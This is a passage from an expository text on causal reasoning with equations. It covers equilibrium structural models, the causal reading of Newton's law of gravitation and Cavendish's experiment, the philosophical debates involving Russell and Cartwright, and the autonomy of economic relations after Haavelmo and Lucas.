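If someone clamps mass 2 at position 2.4, the equation for mass 2 no longer applies, and the equation for mass 1 gives Q₁ = 1.2. Without the labels "mass 1" and "mass 2" on the equations, an analyst might drop the wrong one and get 1.8. In the original differential equations, the left-hand side shows whose motion each equation describes, but at equilibrium every left-hand side is zero. Mooij and colleagues therefore keep the labels and use them to turn the equations into the assignments Q₁ := Q₂/2 and Q₂ := (3 + Q₁)/2, which form a structural model with a loop. They prove that this works if the system always settles into the same state wherever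 it starts, including when someone holds some variables fixed. The structural model no longer shows how quickly the system settles.

A bathtub with a running tap and an open drain is harder to handle. Mooij (2026), in *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models*, simplifies an example that Yumi Iwasaki and Simon published in 1994. At equilibrium, three equations hold:

- balance: outflow = inflow
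- drain: outflow = drain area × √pressure
- weight of the water: pressure = gravity × depth.

Inflow, drain area and gravity are exogenous, with values of 6, 2 and 10 in arbitrary units. The balance equation gives an outflow of 6, the drain equation then gives a pressure of 9, and the last equation gives a depth of 0.9. The causal ordering is outflow → pressure → depth.

The equilibrium ordering describes lasting changes. From moment to moment, the dependence runs the other way, because deeper water presses harder on the drain and pushes more water out. But an extra bucket of water raises the depth only until the surplus has drained away. The equilibrium ordering gives the right answer, for example, when Blom and colleagues ask in the 2020 paper what happens if someone moves the bathtub to the moon. With a sixth of the gravity, the water settles at six times the depth, 5.4, while the pressure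 at the drain stays at 9, because it takes that much to push the inflow out again.

The bathtub also shows that do(x) can be ambiguous. Mooij describes three ways of holding the depth at a chosen value, each of which disables a different equation. With a depth of 0.4, they give:

| What someone does | Equation replaced | Outflow through the drain | Pressure | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | 6 | 9 | 0.9 |
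| Cuts the tub down to height 0.4, so that it overflows | balance | 4 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Disables the drain and sends the inflow straight to the outflow once the water is 0.4 deep | drain | 6 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Seals the tub with a lid at height 0.4 and fills it completely | weight of the water | 6 | 9 | 0.4 |

In the tub with the cut rim, the order reverses to depth → pressure → outflow, and the remaining 2 units of inflow spill over the edge. A standard structural model attaches one equation to each variable, so do(depth = 0.4) can have only one of these three meanings. Mooij instead labels the intervention with the name of the equation it replaces. A reader who finds do(x) in a model of a system at equilibrium should therefore ask how someone would hold x in place.

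### When the equilibrium depends on the starting point

Some systems settle into different states depending on how they began. Blom, Bongers and Mooij's main example is a common chemical reaction. An enzyme E binds a substrate S to form a complex C, which then releases a product and the enzyme. Substrate flows in at a constant rate and the product drains away. If every rate constant is 1, setting the rates of change to zero gives C = 1 and S × E = 2. Possible equilibria therefore include S = 2 with E = 1 and S = 1 with E = 2.

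The level at which the free enzyme settles depends on the total amount of enzyme, E + C, because the reaction neither creates nor destroys enzyme. With a total of 2, the free enzyme settles at 1, and with a total of 3 it settles at 2. This conservation law does not follow from setting the rates to zero.

Blom and colleagues prove that no structural model of the four concentrations can describe this behaviour completely. The level at which each concentration settles when the other three are held fixed determines its structural equation. None of the resulting four equations contains the starting amounts. Every pair with S × E = 2 satisfies all four, although the undisturbed reaction settles at only one such pair.

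Their alternative, a causal constraints model, lists, for each equation, the interventions under which it still holds. The conservation law for the enzyme holds unless someone sets E or C. In a market, supply equals demand unless someone fixes the price. They prove that such a model exists for any system of differential equations that has a unique solution for every starting point and every intervention. These models can also show that a system never settles. In the standard model of predators and prey, such as wolves and deer, the two populations usually cycle, though the equilibrium equations have solutions. If someone holds the number of wolves constant, the deer die out when there are too many wolves and never reach an equilibrium when there are too few.

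Despite the impossibility result, an ordinary structural model describes the other three concentrations completely if the modeller leaves out the complex C and nobody intervenes on it. Causal constraints models lacked the diagrams that make structural models easy to read, at least when Blom and colleagues introduced them. For most purposes it is simpler to keep the structural model and state which interventions it covers.

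### Is the direction only the modeller's choice?

If an analyst can give a formula any direction by choosing which variables to call exogenous, the direction may seem to be a matter of convenience. The economist LeRoy suspects that a similar worry has kept economists away from causal diagrams. They derive their models from assumptions about preferences, endowments and market structure, and those derivations contain no arrows, so they are uneasy about where the arrows in the diagrams come from. *Causal programming* quotes another economist, James Heckman, for whom "causality is in the mind".

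Druzdzel and Simon accept part of this. They say that whether a variable is exogenous depends on where one draws the boundary of the system, and that a causal ordering is no more reliable than the knowledge behind it. But calling a variable exogenous also implies that something outside the system determines its value, and that can be false. For example, an analyst who treats the pressure in a rigid vessel as exogenous would conclude from the gas law that heating makes the vessel expand, which it does not.

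Blom, van Diepen and Mooij make the same point with a room thermometer. Its reading equals the temperature of the room, but if both variables are endogenous, this equation doesn't determine which depends on the other. The reading depends on the temperature if the temperature is exogenous. Treating the reading as exogenous instead makes the temperature depend on it, so warming the thermometer by hand would change the temperature of the room. That is false of most rooms, though it could be true of a different system, in which a person or a thermostat uses the thermometer to control the heating.

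Widening a model's boundary need not change which variable depends on which. The amount of drinking is exogenous in the model of road deaths, but a larger model could make it depend on the price of alcohol. Drinking would still affect accidents, and not the reverse. Modellers can sometimes use data as well as judgement to decide the direction. Peters, Mooij and colleagues (2013), in *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models*, prove that data alone can usually reveal it if the noise is simply added to each effect and no common cause is missing.

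The choice of exogenous variables is not enough by itself, however. Druzdzel and Simon also require each equation to describe a single mechanism, and the gas law shows why. Suppose someone pushes a piston into an insulated cylinder, slowly enough for the gas to stay even throughout. The volume is exogenous, and both the pressure and the temperature respond, so the analyst needs a second equation. Textbooks offer two, in which γ is a constant that depends on the gas:

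- TV^(γ−1) = constant
- PV^γ = constant.

The equations for T and P are equivalent when combined with PV = NkT. For argon, with γ = 5/3, both imply that halving the volume raises the temperature from 300 to 476 kelvin and the pressure from 100 to 317 kPa. But Simon's procedure solves for the temperature first and then the pressure when the analyst uses the equation for T, and in the opposite order with the equation for P.

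Neither equation describes a single mechanism, because physicists derive both by combining the gas law with the conservation of energy. The order therefore depends on what happens in the cylinder, where neither temperature nor pressure comes strictly first while the piston is moving. Molecules rebound faster from the advancing piston, which raises the temperature, and they press harder on the walls because they are faster and more crowded. This favours putting the temperature first, but the energy the molecules gain depends in turn on how hard they press against the piston.

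## What Newton's law of gravitation states

The gas law can run in several directions, depending on what the container holds fixed. Newton's law of gravitation also puts several quantities into one equation:

F = Gm₁m₂/r².

F is the attractive force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between their centres, and G is a constant, 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ in metres, kilograms and seconds. For the Sun and the Earth, F is about 3.5 × 10²² newtons. Dividing F by the Earth's mass gives the Earth's acceleration towards the Sun, GM/r² = 0.0059 m/s², where M is the Sun's mass.

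As a constraint, the formula means only that the masses of any two bodies, and the distance and force between them, satisfy it. The associational and causal readings each add a further claim.

### The law as an association

A joint distribution needs a population, which here could be pairs of bodies, such as the Sun with each of its planets and Jupiter with each of its moons. Every pair has two masses, a distance and a force. Pairs with the same masses and distance always have the same force, so the conditional distribution P(F|m₁, m₂, r) puts all its probability on one value, Gm₁m₂/r². In contrast, the chance of a storm given a low barometer reading was 50%.

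That certainty disappears if someone leaves out a variable. Suppose an astronomer records only the distance of each of the eight planets from the Sun and the Sun's pull on it. Jupiter is five times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, but the Sun pulls it almost 12 times as hard because it has 318 times the Earth's mass. A regression of log force on log distance has a slope of about −0.5, as if the force fell off with the square root of the distance. The slope differs from −2 because the heaviest planets happen to lie far from the Sun, and a solar system with a different arrangement would give another slope. Once the astronomer adds log mass to the regression, the slope for distance is −2.

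An association without exceptions need not be causal, though Karl Pearson's view of causation as the limit of perfect correlation encourages the opposite view. Suppose a barometer never sticks, and a storm follows every day of low pressure and no other day. If the pressure is low on 200 of 1,000 days, P(storm | needle low) is 100%, but P(storm | do(needle low)) is 20%, because moving the needle doesn't change the pressure.

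The philosopher Jenann Ismael gives the general argument in *Causal Content and Global Laws*. Suppose a law implies that A = kB at every moment, where k is a constant, and that a later quantity C depends on A and B. Then A may cause C, B may cause C, or all three may be effects of something earlier. Deciding between these possibilities would require varying A while B stays fixed, but no solution of the law contains such a case. An exact relation therefore makes causes harder to identify than an imperfect one does. The ordinary barometer disagreed with the pressure on 50 of the 1,000 days, and those days helped to show that the needle adds no information once the pressure is known. A perfect barometer would never disagree with the pressure, so this evidence would be missing.

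Newton's laws imply that a planet in a circular orbit of radius r moves at speed √(GM/r), so a planet that moves 10% faster than the Earth must be 17% closer to the Sun. This association is exact, but it can mislead, because it compares planets already in circular orbits and doesn't describe what happens when something pushes one of them. By the same laws, a push that made the Earth move 10% faster would send it outwards, into an elongated orbit that reaches one and a half times its present distance from the Sun.

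### The law as a claim about changes

On the causal reading, the formula gives the response of the force when someone changes a mass or the distance and leaves the rest alone:

| Change | Earth's acceleration (m/s²) | Sun's acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0059 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Sun's mass doubled | 0.0119 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Earth's mass doubled | 0.0059 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Distance doubled | 0.0015 | 0.4 × 10⁻⁸ |

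The claim about what would happen if the Sun's mass doubled is true or false even though nobody can double it. The same holds for a structural equation whose ideal experiment nobody can run.

A planet observed at the Earth's distance from a star with twice the Sun's mass also accelerates at 0.0119 m/s². The causal and associative readings differ in quantities that the formula leaves out, such as the planet's speed. If the observed planet's orbit is circular, it moves at 42 km/s. If the Sun's mass suddenly doubled, the Earth would still be moving at 30 km/s, which is too slow for a circular orbit. It would fall to a third of its present distance from the Sun before moving outward again, and a year would last 141 days.

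The formula also has a more definite direction than the gas law, because the only way to change the gravitational attraction between two bodies is to change a mass or the distance. Tying a rope between them adds a different force but doesn't change the attraction. Therefore, only F := Gm₁m₂/r² works as an assignment. Astronomers use the rearranged form M = ar²/G, where a is the Earth's acceleration, to calculate the Sun's mass, but they are inferring a cause from its effect, like judging the pressure from the needle. Over time there is feedback, because the force changes the bodies' velocities, which change the distance.

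### Planets and lead weights

The astronomers who supplied Newton's evidence could observe the planets, but nobody could move one to see what followed. René Descartes had taught that a whirlpool of fine matter carries the planets round the Sun. Given the right speed at each distance, such a whirlpool would produce much the same motions, but doubling the Sun's mass would not affect the Earth. Newton had arguments against the whirlpools, for example that comets move in directions that would take them against the current.

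Henry Cavendish moved lead weights instead. His *Experiments to Determine the Density of the Earth* (1798) describes an apparatus that John Michell had designed but did not live to use. A light arm six feet long hung from a thin wire, with a lead ball two inches across at each end. Two much larger weights stood close to the balls, on opposite sides, so that both attractions turned the arm the same way. The attraction was at most a fifty-millionth of a ball's weight, so warm air rising along one side of the case could have ruined the measurement. Cavendish therefore shut the apparatus in a room, watched the arm from outside through a telescope and moved the weights with a cord and pulley. According to *June 1798* (2008), an American Physical Society history column, he also kept the room dark to avoid temperature differences and rotated the weights in case they had become magnetic.

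On 5 August the arm rested at 11.5 on its scale with the weights midway. Cavendish moved the weights next to the balls, and the resting point shifted about 18 mm, to 25.8. When he returned them to the midway position, it went back to about 12. The next day the arm moved slightly further and again went back.

He also removed the weights and moved only the iron rods that had carried them. He calculated that the rods' gravity should shift the arm by a fifth of a division on the scale, but the arm moved between half a division and one and a half divisions. Suspecting magnetism, he replaced the iron with copper, although the iron could hardly have changed the result by more than a thirtieth.

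Cavendish intervened on distance by moving the weights and on mass by taking them off. A hidden current might have turned the arm once, but nothing would have made it reverse each time he pulled the cord. He assumed, without testing it, that the force falls with the square of the distance. He needed this assumption for his aim, which was to calculate the density of the Earth by comparing the pull of the lead with the Earth's pull on the same balls.

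### Newton's force without a cause

Newton treated gravity as the cause of motions but declined to say what causes gravity. In the General Scholium, a closing note to the *Principia*, he wrote that he had explained the heavens and the tides by this force, "but I have not yet assigned a cause to gravity". The historian of philosophy Kirsten Walsh asks whether this makes gravity one of the hypotheses Newton claimed to avoid. She compares the note with his *Opticks*, where he tells natural philosophers to reason from effects to causes, and "from Motions to the Forces producing them". Walsh concludes that Newton rejected only causes that nobody could infer from experiment.

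Newton did not explain how one body can act on another across empty space, but this does not weaken the causal reading of his law. How the force responds to the masses and the distance is a separate question, which Cavendish's torsion balance experiment answers without explaining how the bodies act on each other.

### Russell: merely a formula

Bertrand Russell denied that gravitation involves causes. *On the Notion of Cause* (Russell, 1913) recommends removing the word "cause" from philosophy, and gravitation is its main example from physics. In the motions of gravitating bodies, he wrote, nothing can be called a cause or an effect and "there is merely a formula". Given the positions of all the bodies at two moments, we can use the equations to calculate their positions at any other moment, earlier or later. The future therefore "determines" the past in the same sense as the past determines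 the future. By "determines" Russell meant only that one quantity is a function of others.

A stone thrown straight up illustrates this. If air resistance is negligible, its heights in metres, one second apart, obey the rule

next height = 2 × present height − previous height − 9.8.

Suppose the heights at the start and after one, two and three seconds are 0, 15.1, 20.4 and 15.9 m. The rule gives the next height, 15.9 m, from 15.1 and 20.4 m. If we exchange "next" and "previous", the same rule gives the previous height, 0 m, from the same two heights.

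Russell also attacked the principle "same cause, same effect". A penny in a slot machine brings out a ticket, unless an earthquake intervenes. To guarantee the ticket, we would have to include the surroundings in the cause, making it so detailed that it would hardly ever recur. He thought science avoids this difficulty because it relies on the same differential equation holding rather than on a sequence of events recurring. For everyday purposes, he allowed a weaker sense of "cause" that covers any sufficiently frequent sequence, and he accepted that night causes day in this sense. A falling needle also causes storms by that standard, so this sense doesn't help someone decide whether to push the needle.

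In *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies*, an influential reply to Russell, Nancy Cartwright (1979) agreed that the equations of physics are "causally neutral" laws of association and that causal laws cannot be derived from them. But she argued that we need causal laws to make decisions about how to act. Her insurer, TIAA, had written to her that people with its life insurance live longer on average than customers of commercial companies, but that buying a policy would not lengthen her life. Stopping smoking, by contrast, does lengthen lives. In her view, only causal laws can account for the difference between the two strategies, since two worlds could share all their laws of association and differ in their causal laws.

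Engineers have also proposed using gravitation to deflect an asteroid, by keeping a spacecraft beside it. A 20-tonne craft held 200 m from the asteroid's centre would accelerate the asteroid at 3.3 × 10⁻¹¹ m/s² and change its speed by about a millimetre per second in a year.

A follower of Russell can answer that we don't need causes here, because we can solve the equations with and without the spacecraft and compare the results. But the comparison depends on what the two solutions share. The engineers can use only the comparison in which the asteroid has the same position and velocity before the craft arrives and its later path differs. The equations also permit one in which the asteroid has the same position and velocity after the craft leaves and its earlier path differs.

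The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in Physics* describes the same problem for two billiard balls. If someone hits one with a hammer just as they collide, Newton's equations alone do not determine whether the balls' later or earlier motion would have been different.

In *The Art and Science of Cause and Effect*, a 1996 lecture, Pearl (2009) concedes that the equations are symmetric but says physicists continued to "write equations in the office and talk cause–effect in the cafeteria". He cites the philosopher Patrick Suppes, who observed that nearly every issue of *Physical Review* has "cause" or "causality" in at least one title. This is good evidence about how physicists think, but it doesn't refute Russell, who could treat their causal talk as a leftover habit. Pearl's account of intervention even supports Russell in one case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of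 Philosophy, Pearl holds that a model of the whole universe leaves no room for causes, because nothing exists outside the universe to intervene.

Ismael thinks Russell's mistake was to start with the whole universe. One equation could describe how a washing machine's state changes over a full cycle, and that would be enough for prediction. But a mechanic needs to know how each part behaves when its input changes, including changes that never occur while the machine is assembled. Newton's formula for a pair of bodies is a rule for parts. Unlike a rule for the successive states of the actual solar system, it covers the case where the Sun has twice its mass.

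Ismael considers the objection that a good physical theory allows every arrangement of the parts, so its laws for whole universes already contain these answers. She replies that we know which arrangements are possible only because we know how the parts behave, and we learn that by isolating them. Russell recognised the importance of isolation. He noted that if gravitation grew in proportion to distance, the most distant stars would influence the planets most, and we could never discover the law. But he thought isolated systems were important only for discovering laws and had no place in a finished science. The asteroid is a counterexample, because even with a finished science, the engineers would have to treat it as a part that they can act on from outside.

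Russell did not keep to his position. In a 1927 book, quoted in Frisch's *Notes to Causation in Physics* (2020), he wrote that "all science rests upon induction and causality".

### Bodies that also carry a charge

Two 1 kg balls at rest 1 m apart in empty space attract each other with a force of 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ newtons. If each ball is given a negative charge of 86 picocoulombs, the electric repulsion cancels the attraction and the balls stay where they are. Do they still exert a force of 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ newtons on each other?

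Cases like this led Cartwright to argue in 1980 that the law of gravitation, taken as a description of what happens, is false. Cartwright, in *Do the Laws of Physics State the Facts?*, starts from the physicist Richard Feynman's wording, that two bodies exert a force between each other which varies with their masses and distance. She then considers several ways to understand it:

| What the formula gives | Cartwright's objection |
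|---|---|
| The whole force between two bodies | False if they also carry a charge |
| The whole force when only gravity is at work | True, but no help in explaining cases where other forces act |
| One component of the force | Only the total force is real |
| A force that the bodies have the power to produce | Could be true, but nobody has explained how evidence would support such laws |

In an atom the error would be enormous, since the electric force between a proton and an electron is about 10³⁹ times the gravitational force. Cartwright argues that, in general, a law must keep the same form whether or not other causes are present if it is to explain complex cases, but then it does not describe what happens in them.

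Nancy Cartwright objects to component forces because the adding of forces happens only in our calculations. John Stuart Mill had held that each cause has its full effect even in combination. She replies that, on his view, a body that stays still because it is pulled equally left and right has moved several feet in each direction.

The philosopher Lewis Creary argued that component forces are real and that the total force is only the result of a calculation. He defended this view by distinguishing two kinds of law. Laws of causal influence, such as the law of gravitation, give the separate forces. Laws of causal action, such as the rule for adding forces, give the resulting motion. Cartwright finds this plausible as an account of many explanations, but raises two difficulties. The first is that general rules for combining causes are rare. For example, Fick's law relates the diffusion of a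 substance to differences in its concentration. If the temperature also varies, that variation makes the liquid flow too, and the correction physicists add works only for this case.

The other difficulty is that we cannot always find separate influences. The electric forces in a carbon atom alone would produce three energy levels in its ground state. The electrons' spin splits the lowest level into three, so the atom has five levels, none of which is the original lowest one.

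Neither difficulty affects gravitation very much. Cartwright herself says that mechanics may be the only field where a general rule for combining causes is always available. She accepts new theoretical entities if experiments show their causal structure in detail, and Cavendish's experiment comes close to that. When the arm of his apparatus came to rest beside the lead weights, the twisted wire was pulling each ball back as hard as the lead was pulling it forward, so the total sideways force was zero. This result would have refuted the formula if the formula gave the total force, and would have had no bearing on it if the formula held only where gravity acts alone. Cavendish treated the attraction as one component of the total. He calculated the stiffness of the wire from the time the arm took to swing, then used the stiffness to calculate the force needed to hold the arm where it came to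 rest.

The causal reading can also do without a decision about whether components exist. For the charged balls, it is enough to write

total attraction = Gm₁m₂/r² − kq₁q₂/r²,

where q₁ and q₂ are the charges and k is the constant for electric force. Someone who doubles the mass of one ball raises the total from zero to 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ newtons. Someone who removes the charges gets the same total. Each term stays in force when the other changes, which is the autonomy that structural equations require. Cartwright's powers would lead to the same predictions, so for these changes the choice between a component and a power makes no practical difference.

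Hoefer's *For Fundamentalism* defends the laws against a later version of Cartwright's argument, in which a law holds only where physicists can build a suitable model of the situation. Her example, from Otto Neurath, is a banknote fluttering to the ground in a public square. Physics offers no usable model of the wind on the paper, so she sees no reason to believe that Newton's laws of motion govern its fall. Hoefer answers that, by this standard, nobody could believe in a universal law until nearly everything had been reduced to physics. He argues that it is reasonable to expect the same laws inside and outside laboratories, because the same particles make up matter in both. In a reply, Cartwright accepts that a theory can hold outside the laboratory, but only where its own concepts can describe everything relevant.

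However, Hoefer does not defend a causal reading. The laws he has in mind are mathematical equations, and he thinks gravity fits cause and effect badly because Newton's force acts instantly and at a distance. Physicists can also rewrite the theory without a gravitational force, so that bodies curve space and other bodies move accordingly. This changes the account of what acts on what but keeps the structure of the equations.

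This is a good reason not to base the causal reading on the existence of a force. But moving the lead weights turns the arm by the same amount in both versions of the theory, so a claim about what follows from a change holds in both, even if they differ on what happens in between.

### Whether physics contains causes at all

Philosophers still disagree about whether causation belongs to physics. Frisch, in *Causal Explanation in Physics*, describes views ranging from the claim that physics contains no causal explanations to the claim that all its explanations are causal. Neo-Russellians, whose position is popular today, agree with Russell that fundamental physics does not describe causation, but they think other sciences do. They accept that smoking causes cancer and that causal reasoning helps physicists in their work. Ross and Spurrett (2007), in *Notions of Cause*, reach a conclusion close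 to Russell's but reject his belief that everything reduces to physics, and they try to explain why scientists still speak of causes.

John Norton, a philosopher of physics, supports a sceptical view of this kind with an example from Newton's mechanics. A small mass rests at the top of a dome whose surface drops by (2/3g)r^(3/2) at a distance r from the top, measured along the surface, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Newton's laws give the mass an acceleration of √r. The mass satisfies this equation if it stays at the top for ever, but also if it stays until some time T and then slides, with r = (t − T)⁴/144. T can take any value and the mass can slide in any direction, and nothing causes it to start when it does. Norton concludes that no principle of causality holds throughout science, and that calling a theory causal therefore adds nothing to it.

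The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two replies. One is that Newtonian physics excludes forces like the one on this dome, which changes infinitely fast at the top. The gravitational force between bodies doesn't do this as long as they stay apart. The other reply, from the philosopher James Woodward, is that causal thinking can be useful in some parts of physics without applying to all of them.

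Mathias Frisch defends causes in physics with an example from modern gravitation. In 2016 physicists announced that detectors in Washington state and Louisiana had picked up the same gravitational wave, and attributed it to the collision of two black holes. To calculate the collision backwards from the equations, they would have needed to know the state of a region many light-years across. They had only two local signals, and inferred a common cause because the signals matched closely. The equations also allow a wave that arrived from far away, converged on the supposed site of the collision and spread out again. Physicists dismiss this because remote parts of space would have had to be coordinated in advance. They accept coordination afterwards because a common cause would produce it. So they treat past and future differently, although the equations are symmetric in time.

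Frisch argues in *No Place for Causes?* that none of the arguments he examines from the asymmetry of causes succeeds in removing causes from physics. A neo-Russellian can accept the inference but attribute it to the universe having begun with its parts uncorrelated, rather than to the laws. Pearl answers that this lack of correlation is itself a causal assumption. They then disagree about which fact explains the other, and the two detectors cannot settle that.

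For Woodward, a relation such as a law is causal if we can use it to predict what would happen under suitable interventions. He and Pearl both recognise that gravity is a difficult case, because nobody can switch off a gravitational force and replace it with another value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions "soft" interventions as a way around this, in which someone adds an influence and leaves the existing ones in place. A hand catching a falling apple, for example, adds a force while gravity continues to pull. The difficulty also matters less for the causes in Newton's formula than for the force. Cavendish could choose where to put his weights, although he could not set their attraction directly.

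Huw Price accepts the link between causes and actions, but concludes that the difference between cause and effect comes from our position as agents who deliberate and has no basis in the world outside us. In his account, to think of one thing as a cause of another is to think of it as a possible means of bringing the other about. Christopher Gregory Weaver objects in *Causation in Physics* (2025) that lightning was causing thunder long before there was anyone to deliberate. Price could answer that we describe even the distant past from our own position, but he would then have to explain why one direction of description works so much better than the other, whoever is describing.

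Weaver goes further than Frisch and Woodward by claiming that causation is part of what some of the best fundamental theories describe. He points out that Frisch's defence is compatible with treating causes as mere instruments of reasoning, and that Woodward declines to say what makes causal claims true. One of Weaver's cases is the photoelectric effect, in which light drives electrons out of a metal. If quantum mechanics correctly describes the light as causing this, there is causation in fundamental physics, and reducing it to something else would not remove it.

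Gravitation also poses a problem for Phil Dowe's attempt to locate causes within physics. Dowe defines a causal process as the path through space and time of an object that has a conserved quantity, such as energy or momentum. Weaver objects that a gravitational wave can carry enough energy to break up a planet, but has no such path because it is a ripple in space-time itself. Dowe's definition would therefore exclude the wave that moved the two detectors.

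## Finding how far a formula holds

Near the ground, a body of mass m weighs mg, where g is 9.8 m/s². The formula doesn't include height, but its answer is 1% too high for a body 32 km up, and four times the true weight at a height of one Earth radius. A formula's domain of validity is the range of conditions in which it holds to a stated accuracy. Formulas rarely include their own limits, so anyone using one under new conditions has to find the limits another way.

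### Haavelmo's car

In *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, Haavelmo (1944) gives the example of someone who drives a car repeatedly along a flat, dry road. The driver can establish an accurate relation between the position of the gas pedal and the car's top speed, and then use it to choose a speed. This relation is causal, unlike the one between the needle and the storm, because pressing the pedal changes the speed. But it may stop holding as soon as any working part of the car changes, and it doesn't explain how the car works.

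An example shows why the formula for top speed is so fragile. Suppose pressing the pedal to p per cent of its travel makes the engine push the car with a force of 10p newtons, and the air resists with a force of 0.4v² newtons at a speed of v metres per second. At top speed on a flat road the two forces are equal, so v = 5√p. With the pedal at 36%, the car reaches 30 m/s. On a hill that holds the car back with another 240 newtons, the same pedal position gives only about 17 m/s. The formula v = 5√p fails on the hill, although the relations for the engine and the air still hold.

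Haavelmo calls a relation "confluent" if it comes from combining others, as this one does. A confluent relation is never more autonomous than the relations behind it, and is usually less so. A relation is more autonomous if it holds in a larger share of the structures that the system might have. For a car, the laws of thermodynamics and friction are highly autonomous, because they describe some parts of the car whatever happens to the others. Haavelmo credits much of this to a 1938 memorandum by the economist Ragnar Frisch.

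A long record of success is not the same thing as autonomy. A confluent relation can hold for decades because nothing it depends on happens to change. In Haavelmo's main economic example, such a relation even has the wrong sign for policy. With invented numbers, it starts from two autonomous relations:

- excess lending = −10 × (bank rate − normal rate)
- yearly price rise in % = 0.5 × excess lending.

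Excess lending is what banks lend beyond the savings they take in, and the normal rate is the interest rate at which it would be zero. Suppose the normal rate stays at 5% and the banks charge 4%. Excess lending is then 10, and prices rise by 5% a year. Suppose also that the banks protect themselves by gradually raising their rate, by 0.05 percentage points a year for each unit of excess lending. Dividing one response by the other gives

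yearly price rise in % = 10 × yearly rise in the bank rate.

As long as the banks keep to this habit, prices in the records will rise fastest when the bank rate does. But if a government forces the rate up to 6% at once, excess lending becomes −10 and prices fall by 5% a year, so it would be wrong to conclude from the records that higher interest rates cause inflation. We can't tell from an equation's form whether it has autonomy either, because Haavelmo constructs another model in which an equation of the same form as the one for excess lending has none.

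### The range of a spring

The philosopher James Woodward turned autonomy into a general account of causal explanation in his 2003 book *Making Things Happen*. He defines a relation's range of invariance as the range of interventions under which it continues to hold. The relation between needle and storm may hold in many towns and for many years, but it has no such range, because it fails whenever someone moves the needle. Hooke's law for springs has a limited range, but Woodward still counts it as explanatory, unlike philosophers who required explanations to cite laws without exceptions.

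Suppose a 20 cm spring stretches 1 cm for every 100 g hung from it, up to 1 kg. For a 2 kg weight, the formula gives a length of 40 cm, but the real spring might stretch to 50 cm and stay at 28 cm after someone takes the weight off. An engineer couldn't foresee this from measurements up to 1 kg, but could from the explanation of the law. The atoms in the wire sit where attraction and repulsion balance, and when they are displaced slightly, a force proportional to the displacement moves them back. Under too much strain, layers of atoms slip past each other and don't return. An engineer who knows the metal and the thickness of the wire can therefore estimate the limit without ruining the spring.

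Finding a range of invariance requires interventions that affect the outcome only through the variable being set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes a doctor who gives patients a useless drug. They recover faster because being treated encourages them, so the link between drug and recovery still holds when the doctor intervenes, even though the drug doesn't cause the faster recovery.

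### Relations that change when policy does

In economics, the parts of the system are people, who may notice a new policy and adapt to it. Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, argued that this undermined the way governments used the large economic models of the time. He accepted that the models forecast well over short periods, but forecasters achieved this by refitting the equations often, ignoring data from before 1947 and adjusting the constants after each run of errors. These practices are sensible for predicting the next quarter, but they would be odd if the equations described fixed mechanisms, as a government assumes when it uses them to compare policies.

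One of his examples is a tax credit for firms that buy machines. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effect of such a credit from the yearly cost of using a machine, assuming that firms expect every tax change to last. Suppose a machine costs 100 and loses 15% of its value in a year, and capital costs 14% a year. A 10% credit also lowers the price of used machines by 10%, because they compete with new ones.

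| What the firm expects | Price paid, with a year's interest | Value after a year | Cost of a year's use |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credit in either year | 114 | 85 | 29 |
| Credit in both years | 102.6 | 76.5 | 26.1 |
| Credit this year only | 102.6 | 85 | 17.6 |
| Credit next year only | 114 | 76.5 | 37.5 |

A permanent credit lowers the cost by 2.9. If firms know the credit comes and goes every year, the cost is 19.9 lower in a year with the credit than in a year without, so investment responds about seven times as strongly. For a credit that lasts one year on average and is absent for five, Lucas gets a ratio of 4.5, which he thinks delays in investment would reduce somewhat. The machines and the firms' desire for profit are the same in each case, and only the expectations differ. An equation fitted under one set of expectations therefore doesn't hold under another.

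His best-known case is the Phillips curve, a relation between inflation and unemployment that governments hoped to exploit. Lucas explains it by supposing that sellers can't immediately tell a general rise in prices from a rise in their own market. They produce more when prices rise faster than they expected, for example according to

output above trend in % = 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation).

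While inflation averages 2% and people expect 2%, the recorded percentage gap between output and its trend follows the line "0.5 × inflation − 1". A government that reads this line causally will expect 6% inflation to raise output 2% above trend. Once sellers expect 6%, however, output returns to trend while inflation stays at 6%. The factor 0.5 can also fall, because if policy makes prices more erratic, sellers will attribute more of each price rise to general inflation and respond less.

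Lucas's alternative is to model people's decisions, including how they forecast. He thought this could give good estimates for stable, well-understood rules, but not for improvised policies, since nobody could say how people would interpret them. Keynesian economists doubted that shifting expectations explained the inflation and unemployment of the 1970s. Their objection concerns how much the coefficients changed and does not affect the logic of Lucas's argument. A speaker at a 1963 meeting, the *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, had already suggested that a parameter may carry over to a new economic regime when the expected value of y for a given x does not. In the town with the job training, that parameter is the coefficient of X in Y = X + 2Z + V, which equals 1. The equation still holds after the town takes over the assignment of hours.

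### Kepler's formula on Jupiter's moons

Lucas could say when the Phillips curve would fail because he had an explanation of it. Astronomy offers a cleaner example. Johannes Kepler found in 1618 that the planets obey

T² = a³,

where T is the time a planet takes to go round the Sun, in years, and a is its average distance from the Sun in astronomical units (AU), the distance between the Earth and the Sun. Jupiter's moon Io orbits at 0.00282 AU from Jupiter. Putting this into the formula gives 0.00015 years, or 0.055 days. Io actually takes 1.77 days, 32 times as long.

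Newton's theory explains the discrepancy. For a small body that orbits a mass M, it gives

T² = (4π²/GM) a³.

For the Sun, the bracket equals 1 in Kepler's units, so M does not appear in his formula. For orbits around another body, T² = a³/M, with M in solar masses. Jupiter's moon Callisto orbits every 16.69 days at a distance of 0.01259 AU, so Jupiter's mass is 1/1047 of the Sun's. Io's period should therefore be √1047 × 0.055 days, or 1.77 days, which matches the observed period.

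The theory also shows that Kepler's formula is slightly wrong even for the planets. The exact expression contains the sum of the Sun's and the planet's masses, so a heavy planet completes its orbit in slightly less time than T² = a³ predicts. For Jupiter the difference is two days in a period of almost 12 years.

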